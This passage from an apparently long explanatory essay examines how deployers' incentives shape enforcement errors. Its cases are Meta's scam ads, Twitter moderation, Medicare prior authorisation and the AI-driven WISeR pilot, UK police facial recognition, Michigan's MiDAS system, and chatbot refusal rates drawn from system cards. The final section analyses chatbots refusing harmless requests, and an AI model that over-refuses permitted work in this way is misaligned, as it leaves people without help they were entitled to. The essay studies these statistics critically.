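| Scammer $12, honest advertiser $9 | Scammer wins and pays $9 | Scammer wins and pays $11.25 |
| Scammer $10, honest advertiser $9 | Scammer wins and pays $9 | Honest advertiser wins and pays $8 |

In the first auction, the scam ad still runs and the platform earns $2.25 more. In the second, the scam ad disappears and the platform loses $1. Total revenue falls only if auctions of the second kind are more than 2.25 times as common as the first. Meta's tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, which suggests the penalty pushed out some scams. The scammers who keep winning are those who can pay the most, and they may also take the most from their victims.

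The penalty can also change which advertisers the platform bans. In the earlier example, a wrongful ban cost the platform $190 and a missed fraudster cost it $10, which gave a threshold of 95%. Now suppose the platform can impose a surcharge. If the advertiser is honest, this costs the platform $20 in lost business and the advertiser $10. If the advertiser is a fraudster, the extra payment reduces the platform's loss to $4, and the victims lose $354 instead of $590 because fewer ads run. These are the average costs for an account with a 90% chance of being fraudulent:

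| | Ban | Surcharge | Allow at the normal price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the platform | $19 | $5.60 | $9 |
| Cost to everyone | $20 | about $325 | $540 |

The surcharge is the platform's cheapest option when the chance of fraud is between 77% and 98%, so the platform now keeps accounts between 95% and 98% that it used to ban. A surcharge therefore reduces harm when the platform would otherwise have let the advertiser continue at the normal price, but increases harm when it replaces a ban. Meta presented its penalty as a measure for advertisers below the ban threshold, but in Beijing Tengze's case the higher price may have replaced a ban.

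An overseer should ask how many accounts pay the surcharge, how many of them later prove fraudulent, and how much the platform earns from them. The overseer should also consider the honest advertisers who pay it. For them, the surcharge is a milder false positive than a ban, but it raises the price of every ad they buy.

### Enforcing where regulators look

A company's leniency can also depend on what regulators are likely to see. In 2024 Japanese regulators were checking for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads. Reuters reports that Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for there, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up, until they found none for four days in a row. A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't impose the identity checks that Meta had feared.

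Meta replied that an ad deleted from the library also disappears from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library means fewer scams overall. The deletions did protect people from those ads, but once staff had cleaned up the results of popular searches, nobody could use those searches to estimate how common scam ads were elsewhere on the platform. An overseer should use a random sample of ads, or at least change the search terms often and keep them private.

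Meta then made the tactic part of its playbook for other countries. About a year before a government was likely to require identity checks, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme and ask for time to let the scheme work. Six months later, it would check new and risky advertisers. If the government still made checks compulsory for all advertisers, Meta would ask for an extension. Staff estimated that checking all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8%. They also thought Meta could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks.

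Taiwan required identity checks and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan, and the company complied. In Meta's tests, the checks immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required them. But Meta's advertising system then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, so measuring such a rule only in the country that adopted it overstates the benefit.

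### Regulators and courts since then

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk Meta identified remained largely unchanged over four annual assessments. The Commission also says Meta failed to adapt its measures against fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. The Commission wants effective ways to establish who is behind an ad, such as identity checks. If it confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

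Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report. The company can still defend itself before the Commission decides. The published findings are about how well Meta assessed and reduced the risk, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim that large advertisers got more chances.

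In the United States, the attorney general of the Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles. A federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions over nearly $30 million in investor losses because federal securities law bars such state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that another federal judge threw out a private suit in June.

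Other cases continue. The Consumer Federation of America disputes Meta's reliance on Section 230, the law that shields platforms from many claims over what others post (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). In another case, Meta argued in September that its terms of service don't promise to keep all misleading content away from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). A dismissal on either ground would leave the losses with the victims and keep Meta's cost of missing a scam ad low, but it wouldn't show that Meta enforced its rules evenly.

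### Hate, scams and adult content on Twitter

Outsiders can sometimes measure uneven enforcement without leaked documents like Meta's. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet in the sample. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

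About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. To separate enforcement from ordinary deletion, the researchers compared each category with neutral tweets, adjusting for language and for characteristics of the tweet and its author. Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The researchers found no clear difference for hateful tweets. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and hateful tweets that attracted more attention were, if anything, less likely to disappear. In its transparency report for late 2021, Twitter had listed hate speech among the categories it acted on most.

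Part of this gap may be technical. Scammers often post in bulk from fake accounts, which a platform can recognise without understanding each tweet. Hate speech is harder to detect, and no AI model that the researchers tested could find most of it without also flagging many harmless tweets. However, the best models ranked hateful tweets highly, with about half of them in the top 3.2% of scores. Since only about 0.29% of tweets were hateful, a million tweets would contain 2,900 hateful ones, and reviewers could find roughly 1,450 of them by reading the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets. Automatically removing all 32,000 would be wrong about 95% of the time, but human reviewers could use the ranking to decide what to read first.

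Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which reviewers started with the tweets that scored highest for hate and early engagement. They estimated the cost of preventing 80% of users' exposure to hate and compared it with the largest fines the law allowed.

| | Estimated annual cost | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| English worldwide | 1.3% of global revenue | 10% of global turnover (UK) |
| German | $21 million | €50 million (Germany) |
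| All eight languages | 7.9% of global revenue | 10% of global turnover (UK) |

With Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion, the English figure is about $66 million. The total for all eight languages is not significantly below the UK limit, and no single country's law covers all that content. The UK limit is also a maximum, so the fine a platform expects may be lower. German law already required platforms to remove illegal hate speech, yet hateful content in German was no more likely to disappear than hateful content in languages without such a law. The researchers suggest that this may be because Germany fined platforms for poor reporting and procedures, not for failing to remove content.

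The study covers text from one day, and Twitter changed owners during the five months. It is good evidence that Twitter could have afforded to remove much more hate speech, but the researchers had no revenue figures for each category, so it doesn't show that Twitter protected hateful users because they were profitable. Saving money on reviewers would produce the same result.

An audit of Twitter's advertising gives more direct evidence about paying customers. Twitter allowed adult content in ordinary posts but banned it in ads. For *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2024), Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou collected nearly 35,000 ads between July and December 2022. About 38% broke the ban, and about 63% of those disappeared within two weeks. Most of the violating ads that stayed up used the same template as many that Twitter had removed: a full stop followed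 by a string of sexual words.

Only 2.8% of violating ads in Japanese disappeared, compared with 21% in Indonesian and 24% in Arabic. In English, about 70% disappeared, even assuming that all the surviving violations in other languages were in English. A weak Japanese detector would explain this pattern at least as well as an effort by Twitter to protect a valuable market. Japanese was the second most common language among the ads, but English was the most common and had the strictest enforcement. The Japanese figure is based on only five removals, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether Twitter or the advertiser had deleted an ad.

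### Tests an overseer can run

An overseer with legal access to a platform's records should ask for a list of flagged accounts, with each account's fraud score, number of ads and violations, revenue, any special protection, and the times of the flag and any action. It can then make the following comparisons, but should first rule out an innocent explanation for any difference it finds.

| Compare | Between | Innocent explanation |
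|---|---|---|
| Strikes before a ban, per 1,000 ads | Small and large customers | Large customers' strikes are for milder violations |
| Time from flag to removal, and views in that time | Protected and ordinary accounts | Protected accounts have more difficult cases |
| Violation rates | Exempt and ordinary accounts | Exempt accounts have better records |
| Share of known violations removed | Categories such as scams and hate | Some categories are harder to recognise |
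| Share of violations flagged, and share of flagged ones removed | Languages | The detector is weak in some languages |
| Violation rates before and after a regulator's deadline | Countries with and without the deadline | Scammers changed their targets |

The comparison by language needs both the share of violations the system flags and the share of flagged violations that staff remove. If the system flags few of the violations in Japanese, the company needs a better detector, but a better detector won't help if staff leave flagged violations up.

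Fraud scores allow a direct test of whether large customers get special treatment. Suppose a platform's policy is to ban everyone who scores 95% or more, and its records show the following. (The numbers are invented.)

| Accounts scoring at least 95% | Small customers | Large customers |
|---|---|---|
| Banned within a day | 1,800 | 80 |
| Banned later | 160 | 60 |
| Still active after 30 days | 40 | 60 |
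| Total | 2,000 | 200 |

After 30 days, 2% of the small accounts and 30% of the large ones are still active. The overseer should have independent reviewers examine a random sample from each group without knowing the customers' revenue. If about 95% of each group is fraudulent, the platform is giving large customers extra chances. If only 70% of the large accounts are fraudulent, the scores are poorly calibrated for large customers and some of the delay was sensible, but the platform should correct the scores instead of quietly making exceptions.

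Comparison with a group that lacks the suspected incentive makes the case stronger, as it did with state troopers and speeding tickets. A platform could compare how it enforces the same scam rule on paid ads and on unpaid posts, or how strictly review teams enforce it when they answer to the sales department and when they don't. It could also look at changes over time. If enforcement loosens whenever a sales team is about to miss its target, and the mix of violations stays the same, revenue is a plausible cause.

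Outsiders without access to records can try placing matched ads. Reuters ran ads for an implausible investment through agencies linked to Meta's Chinese partners. The ads went live within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people in a week. In an earlier test without such an agency, Horwitz had confirmed that Meta's systems often shut down flagged ads immediately. A proper audit would repeat this many times, keeping the text, budget and target countries the same for both routes and assigning ads to routes at random. It would also need safeguards such as those Reuters used, which included having lawyers review the ads beforehand and telling everyone who responded that the ads were a test.

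### What would count against a revenue explanation

Profit is a much weaker explanation for leniency if the gap between customers disappears when the overseer compares accounts with the same score, kind of violation and violation rate. It is also a weaker explanation if the deployer is just as lenient where it has no money at stake. For example, if a platform takes as long to remove unpaid scam posts as paid scam ads, a shortage of reviewers is the more likely cause of the delay.

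A simple revenue motive doesn't explain why a platform would be strictest in its most profitable market, as Twitter apparently was with adult ads in English. It also doesn't explain why a platform would close a gap in enforcement as soon as a better detector arrives, without any new law or bad publicity.

Decisions that cost the deployer money also count as evidence. Meta accepted slightly lower revenue in its tests of penalty bids, and for half a year it ran a crackdown in China that threatened a business worth $18 billion a year. If it had continued the crackdown, or ended it because the banned share had reached the level in the rest of the world, the revenue explanation would be much weaker. But according to a Meta document from February 2025, managers gave up on matching the rest of the world and aimed only to keep China's share of the harm from growing. Meta told Reuters it did this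 to concentrate on the most serious risks to users worldwide. Internal records comparing the harm per dollar of enforcement in China and elsewhere could test that defence.

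## Check whether the deployer gains from false alarms

A health insurer can gain from a false alarm, as an advertising platform can from a miss. If the insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation and neither the patient nor the doctor objects, the error stands and the insurer saves the price of the operation.

An overseer can estimate whether false positives pay. Let S be what the deployer gains if a wrongful decision stands, K what it loses if someone gets the decision reversed (staff time and any penalty), and r the chance of a reversal. On average, each false positive earns the deployer (1 − r) × S − r × K. That amount is positive unless

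**r ≥ S / (S + K)**

Suppose a treatment costs an insurer $1,000 and a successful appeal adds $100 in staff time (both numbers are invented). Wrongful denials then save the insurer money unless patients win appeals against at least 91% of them.

In the cost matrix, a wrongful denial now has a negative private cost because it saves the insurer money. A correct denial also saves money, so the insurer would do best to deny every request, however badly the patient seems to need the treatment.

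### About 9% of denials corrected

Insurers often require *prior authorisation*, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. It applies to at least some services for 99% of people in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of the government's traditional Medicare. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member. Money they don't spend on care can become profit, although federal rules require them to spend at least 85% of revenue on care and on improving it.

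The health policy organisation KFF compiled the insurers' own figures for 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Full or partial denials | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appeals | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Successful appeals | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

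Multiplying the last two percentages shows that appeals corrected about 9% of denials. The other 91% stood, nearly all because nobody appealed.

The 80.7% isn't an error rate, since patients and doctors choose which denials to contest. The share of wrongful denials that appeals correct also depends on how many of the roughly 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong. If one in ten was, about 360,000 wrongful denials were never appealed, and appeals corrected only about half of all wrongful denials. For appeals to correct 91%, as in the invented example, no more than about one in 100 of the unappealed denials could have been wrong.

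Yet insurers approved more than 92% of requests, which the simple calculation can't explain. A wrongful denial must cost them more than the staff time for an appeal. Members can switch plans, doctors can refuse to work with an insurer, regulators can investigate, and an untreated condition may become more expensive to treat. The law also requires insurers to apply Medicare's coverage rules. Any of these could outweigh the saving, particularly for urgent care, but the published figures don't show how much each matters.

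### Why a low denial rate can mislead

Insurers differ greatly in how often they require approval. Multiplying requests per member by the share denied gives a more useful comparison.

| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

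UnitedHealth denied three times the share of requests that Elevance did, but the two had about the same number of denials per member. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for routine services that it almost always approves. Centene is the insurer to investigate first, because it had nearly three times as many denials per member as the others and reversed 95.5% of those that people appealed. Its members may have different health needs, but that wouldn't by itself explain why it reversed so many denials on appeal.

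Since March 2026, insurers in several government programmes have had to post some of these figures on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first set, which covers 2025. Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes, and private companies often manage it. The Marketplace sells individual plans under the Affordable Care Act.

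| Large insurers, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The rise in Medicare Advantage denial rates from 7.7% to 12% doesn't show that insurers became stricter. The 12% figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by membership. This weighting raises the average because insurers that receive few requests per member tend to deny a larger share of them. If UnitedHealth and Elevance had the same number of members, their average denial rate for 2024 would be 8.5% weighted by members but 6.4% weighted by requests.

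Medicare Advantage's higher rate of successful appeals may be a good sign. When one of its insurers upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers examine first appeals more carefully. If so, the prospect of outside review leads insurers to correct errors even in cases the reviewer never sees.

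### What the insurers' figures leave out

Insurers don't have to report how many appeals they received in 2025, so nobody can repeat the 9% calculation for that year from the required figures. Three other gaps make it hard to connect the denials to AI systems or to profit.

The figures don't separate AI decisions from human ones. Half of standard requests got an answer within about a day, which suggests a lot of automation. But software that approves simple requests quickly may not be involved in denials. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that insurers face lawsuits over algorithms for care after a hospital stay. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many decisions they made with such technology.

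The figures also don't show why an appeal succeeded. The insurer may have misread the original request, which would be its own error. Or the doctor may have left out a test result and supplied it later, in which case the denial may have been reasonable given the poor evidence, though the patient waits in both cases.

The figures also combine all services. An insurer that mostly denies cosmetic procedures and one that mostly denies chemotherapy could report the same rate. The government intends to require Medicare Advantage plans to report figures by service in 2027.

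Insurers have a serious argument for keeping prior authorisation. Some treatments cost a lot and do little good, or even harm the patient, and doctors paid per treatment have a reason to provide too many. Prior authorisation is one of the few tools insurers have against this. Traditional Medicare began requiring it for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips and saved about $650 million over four years. The Federal Register notice *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports no adverse effect on the quality of care or access to it.

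Traditional Medicare also shows that reviewers can deny many requests without profiting from it. Its regional contractors, which the government reimburses for the cost of their reviews, refused 22.9% of requests in 2024. Medicare had chosen the services under review because of overuse or doubtful need, so a high denial rate was likely. We therefore can't infer an insurer's motive from its denial rate without comparing rates for the same services.

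### How Medicare's AI pilot pays for denials

In January 2026 the US government began paying companies for denials in traditional Medicare. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers services such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators in six states. In each state, a different technology company reviews doctors' requests for approval and is encouraged to use AI. If a doctor treats a patient without requesting approval first, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

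CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, sets out the payment for each denial before treatment:

**payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier**

The *benchmark* estimates the spending that the denial averted. It is usually the average amount Medicare paid over the previous 12 months for visits in that state that included the service. For a denial after treatment, CMS uses the actual bill. The *discount* removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway. It equals the share of such claims that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The *quality multiplier* reflects the company's scores for accuracy and timeliness.

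For example, KFF puts the average 2024 price of a nerve stimulator at $17,200, including everything else Medicare paid for at the same visit. With a hypothetical 10% discount, the averted spending is $15,480, and a quarter of that is $3,870.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment for one denial |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $3,870 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $3,676.50 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $3,483 |

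The company earns nothing for an approval.

CMS applies the multiplier to all of a company's payments for the quarter. Suppose the company makes 200 correct denials and earns $774,000. If it then wrongly denies 100 more requests and its score falls to the lowest band, its payment for every denial drops by 10%. Before its own handling costs, the company still earns more than it would have without the wrongful denials, unless doctors get at least 78 of them reversed.

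The quality adjustment alone therefore doesn't outweigh the reward for denying. It can't further penalize a company whose inaccurate denials have already put it in the lowest band.

CMS also relies on other safeguards. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a clinician must review every denial, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each review. The company receives at most one payment per patient per service. If a resubmission or appeal succeeds, it gets no payment or has to return the money. CMS can also audit companies, withhold their payments or expel them.

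The cost of resubmissions deters a company less when the service is expensive. If each reversal costs the company $100, it profits from wrongly denying the nerve stimulator unless doctors reverse at least 97% of such denials. For a $400 service with the same discount, the payment is only $90, and a 47% reversal rate removes the profit. So an auditor should check expensive services first, even though cheap ones account for most requests.

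Companies may also refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient documentation, and the guide's payment conditions don't exclude such refusals if the request contains certain basic details. If the doctor gives up within 120 days, the company can be paid for refusing a treatment that the patient needed. An auditor should therefore look separately at requests that were denied for missing documents and never resubmitted.

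A planned exemption could reduce the number of unnecessary reviews, but whether a doctor qualifies depends on the company's own decisions. Doctors with at least ten requests and an approval rate of at least 90% would no longer need permission. A doctor with 18 approvals out of 20 would qualify, but one with 17 would not, unless the company had chosen a lower threshold. Companies earn nothing from exempt doctors, so they have a reason to keep doctors just below the threshold.

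The threat of expulsion might still outweigh all this, since a company could lose years of income. That depends on whether audits find wrongful denials and whether CMS acts on them.

### WISeR's first year

Early approval rates varied, and they don't measure how many denials were wrong. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that Cohere Health, which reviews the requests in Texas, approved about 62% of them initially and 84% after physicians had reviewed the rest. The physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the first step hadn't (22 of every 38). Critics compare the 84% with approval rates above 90% in Medicare Advantage. But traditional Medicare's existing reviewers, who don't profit from denials, approved only 77% of requests in 2024, though for a different list of doubtful services.

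Oklahoma's reviewer, Humata Health, told Think Global Health that it approves 88% of requests immediately. In Washington state, Virtix Health denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to documents that EFF obtained by suing the government. Unless Washington's doctors send far weaker requests than Oklahoma's, the two companies probably apply the same coverage rules very differently. Giving both companies the same sample of requests would test this.

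Letters from CMS show that it noticed some problems quickly. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS warned four of the six companies between January and March. It questioned Virtix about its "denial patterns", but most complaints were about delays. Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, Zyter in Arizona had sent no letters, and Innovaccer in Ohio had missed an extended deadline for opening its website. Companies don't earn money by leaving cases undecided, so a rushed start explains these failures better than the payment formula. Genzeon and Zyter said they had since fixed most of the problems.

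Delays can still hurt patients. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks in total. The state's hospital association ran the survey, and a senator who opposes the pilot published it, so its sample and purpose are both reasons for caution.

The best evidence on treatment comes from a study of health records by Neprash and Barnett, summarised in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). In the first six months, patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services than trends elsewhere would predict. The gap was largest in the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, points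 out that the data include patients outside Medicare. If their care didn't change, the drop among Medicare patients was larger.

Neprash says the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. This is a selective labels problem, because nobody observes how an untreated patient would have fared with the treatment. Some of the drop in care may also come from doctors who stopped requesting approval. Their patients don't appear in any denial rate and have no denial to appeal. The companies earn nothing from these patients, but Medicare saves the full price of their care, so the government also has a reason not to search thoroughly for necessary care that patients missed.

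Politicians have fought over the pilot all year. In May the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. In June a Republican-led House committee approved a spending bill to cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Opponents objected to private companies slowing down care that doctors had recommended, while Republican senator Mike Crapo argued that Medicare's payment system rewards doctors for a high volume of services, Healthcare Dive reports. Both sides have identified a real incentive. The temporary law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of Congress in January.

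### When police want more leads

A deployer can also gain something other than money from false alarms. British police use facial recognition to compare a suspect's image, such as a security camera still, with about 19 million custody photographs. A possible match gives investigators a lead. If the match is wrong, the police lose some time, but an innocent person may come under suspicion without ever learning why.

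In September 2024 police chiefs learned that a review by the National Physical Laboratory had found that facial recognition produced more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches returning possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Its documents describe the higher threshold's "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

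According to the laboratory's published report, searches at one of the lower settings it tested produced false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, almost 100 times the rate for white women.

The police had a reasonable concern, because a higher threshold can also lose true matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that, at the setting police use, the system finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person's photograph is in the database. But we can't tell from the drop from 56% to 14% how many true matches the higher threshold lost, because that depends on how often the suspect is in the database. Here are two possibilities, assuming the 99% applies to real police images at the lower threshold.

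| Out of 100 searches | Suspect is in the database in 14 | Suspect is in the database in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold finds the suspect | about 14 | about 50 |
| Lower threshold returns only wrong faces | about 42 | about 6 |
| Higher threshold loses the suspect | possibly none | at least 35 |

In the first case the police lost almost nothing but false leads, while in the second they lost most of their true ones. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, so the change removed possible matches from roughly 10,500 of them. Following up a random sample of those would have shown which case was closer to the truth. The laboratory's false positive rates can't show this, because they may come from a different setting, clearer images or a smaller set of photographs.

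Even if the higher threshold lost many true matches, that wouldn't justify ignoring the people wrongly matched. A full count of those harmed would include both the victims of crimes that police fail to solve and innocent people under investigation. When the forces complained about getting fewer leads, they counted true and false leads together.

The Home Office's main defence is that the software doesn't decide anything. A trained operator and then an investigator must compare the faces, and police need other evidence before they act. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. Human checks reduce the harm from false matches, but some people are still more likely than others to be falsely matched.

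Outside correction was difficult because the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, didn't know about the problem. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office and the police chiefs also refused to tell reporters which threshold was in use.

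The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025 and said it had bought a new algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned operational tests for early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to examine the existing system. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that the data regulator has since audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted all of them at least in part. In its report, the regulator called for better checks on accuracy and bias, clearer records and stronger senior oversight.

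Forces will still have to choose a threshold with the new algorithm, and the fair settings help only if forces use them. An overseer should ask what the current threshold is, who can change it, and what share of possible matches later proved correct for each group.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when a false positive brings in money directly. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that checked benefit claims against employers' records for signs of fraud. One method spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for the first month and then claimed benefits could appear to have earned wages while unemployed.

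The system sent such people a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't reply within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without human review. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount and 12% annual interest. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

A person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000 before interest. If reversing such a finding cost the agency $100, false findings would make money unless at least 98% of them were reversed. Many people learned of the accusation only when the agency started collecting, after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. The state fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. This growth shows that the state had a financial reason not to look for errors, but it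 doesn't measure the errors themselves, because some of the money came from real fraud.

The agency's later review covered about 22,400 fully automated findings and reversed 93% of them. This figure is much closer to an error rate than the results of ordinary appeals, because it doesn't depend on who complained. Bad design caused these mistakes. The penalties help explain why the agency could let them continue for almost two years without losing money, but they don't prove that officials wanted false accusations.

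Outside pressure forced the correction. Workers and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. In 2017, legislators reduced the penalties, and a settlement committed the agency to reviewing past cases. It refunded about $21 million.

Refunds took away what the state had gained from the errors, but they didn't make an error cost the state more than a correct decision. People who had lost homes or gone bankrupt wanted compensation for those losses too. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings had stopped.

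## Apply the same test to chatbots

A chatbot makes a false positive when it refuses a harmless request and a false negative when it helps with a harmful one. If it refuses to answer a nurse's question about an overdose, the nurse notices at once and can complain or try a competitor. If it helps a swindler write a convincing letter, the swindler has no reason to complain, and the person who receives the letter probably never learns that a chatbot wrote it. The company therefore loses customers when its chatbot refuses harmless requests, while most of the harm from false negatives falls on strangers.

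These costs would push a company towards answering too much, except where failing to refuse could cause a disaster that brings lawsuits or new laws. In those cases, the company would rather refuse too much.

### What the developers publish

Companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards or model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers both errors. The company tested harmful and harmless requests on the same 16 sensitive topics in seven languages, both on the API, which other developers build on, and on its own chatbot site, claude.ai. The site adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that include safety rules.

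| | Harmful requests answered, API | Harmful requests answered, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The two rates cover the same topics, but comparing them doesn't show which error is more common in use, because most real requests are harmless. Suppose Fable 5.1 receives a million requests on these topics and 1,000 of them are harmful. If the test rates held, the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 wrongful refusals. The prompt would be worth using only if a harmful answer did at least 70 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. If one request in ten were harmful, the prompt would prevent more harmful answers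 than it would cause wrongful refusals.

Some of the misses are also debatable. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API comes from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the request but then give details meant to make drug use safer. Anthropic grades strictly and counted many of these answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use, though a public health worker might consider some of them good.

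### How the errors have moved

Anthropic revises its tests, so the safest comparisons are between models in the same card. *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, includes one such comparison.

| Compared in the same card | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% |
| Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% |
| | | |
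| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% |
| Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1) | 5.33% | 0% |

In both pairs, the newer model refuses less and misses more, as it would if someone had raised the threshold for refusing. However, illegal drugs account for almost all of the rise in misses in the Mythos Preview comparison, so Anthropic's models may have become more willing to discuss one subject without becoming more lenient in general. Misses have also fallen between versions, from 2.73% for Opus 4 to 1.24% for Opus 4.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*.

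Models' scores on the refusal test are already close to 0%, so it can't measure much further decline. Harder harmless requests would show whether refusals are still falling.

Models that carry out tasks as agents have moved towards both more compliance and more refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious ones least often. On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Commercial pressure towards compliance would explain Opus 5.5's results better than Sonnet 5's.

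OpenAI's figures are harder to use for this purpose. Its main measure in a 2025 card, "not_unsafe", was the share of answers that don't break its policy, so a chatbot that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI has also described a standard test set that covers wrongful refusals. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on a later card, thezvi complains that OpenAI's mental health tests check for policy violations but not whether an answer helped the user. The direction of change can also depend on the version. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking resisted manipulation better than its predecessor while GPT-5.2 Instant did worse, partly because of grading errors. OpenAI warns in the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

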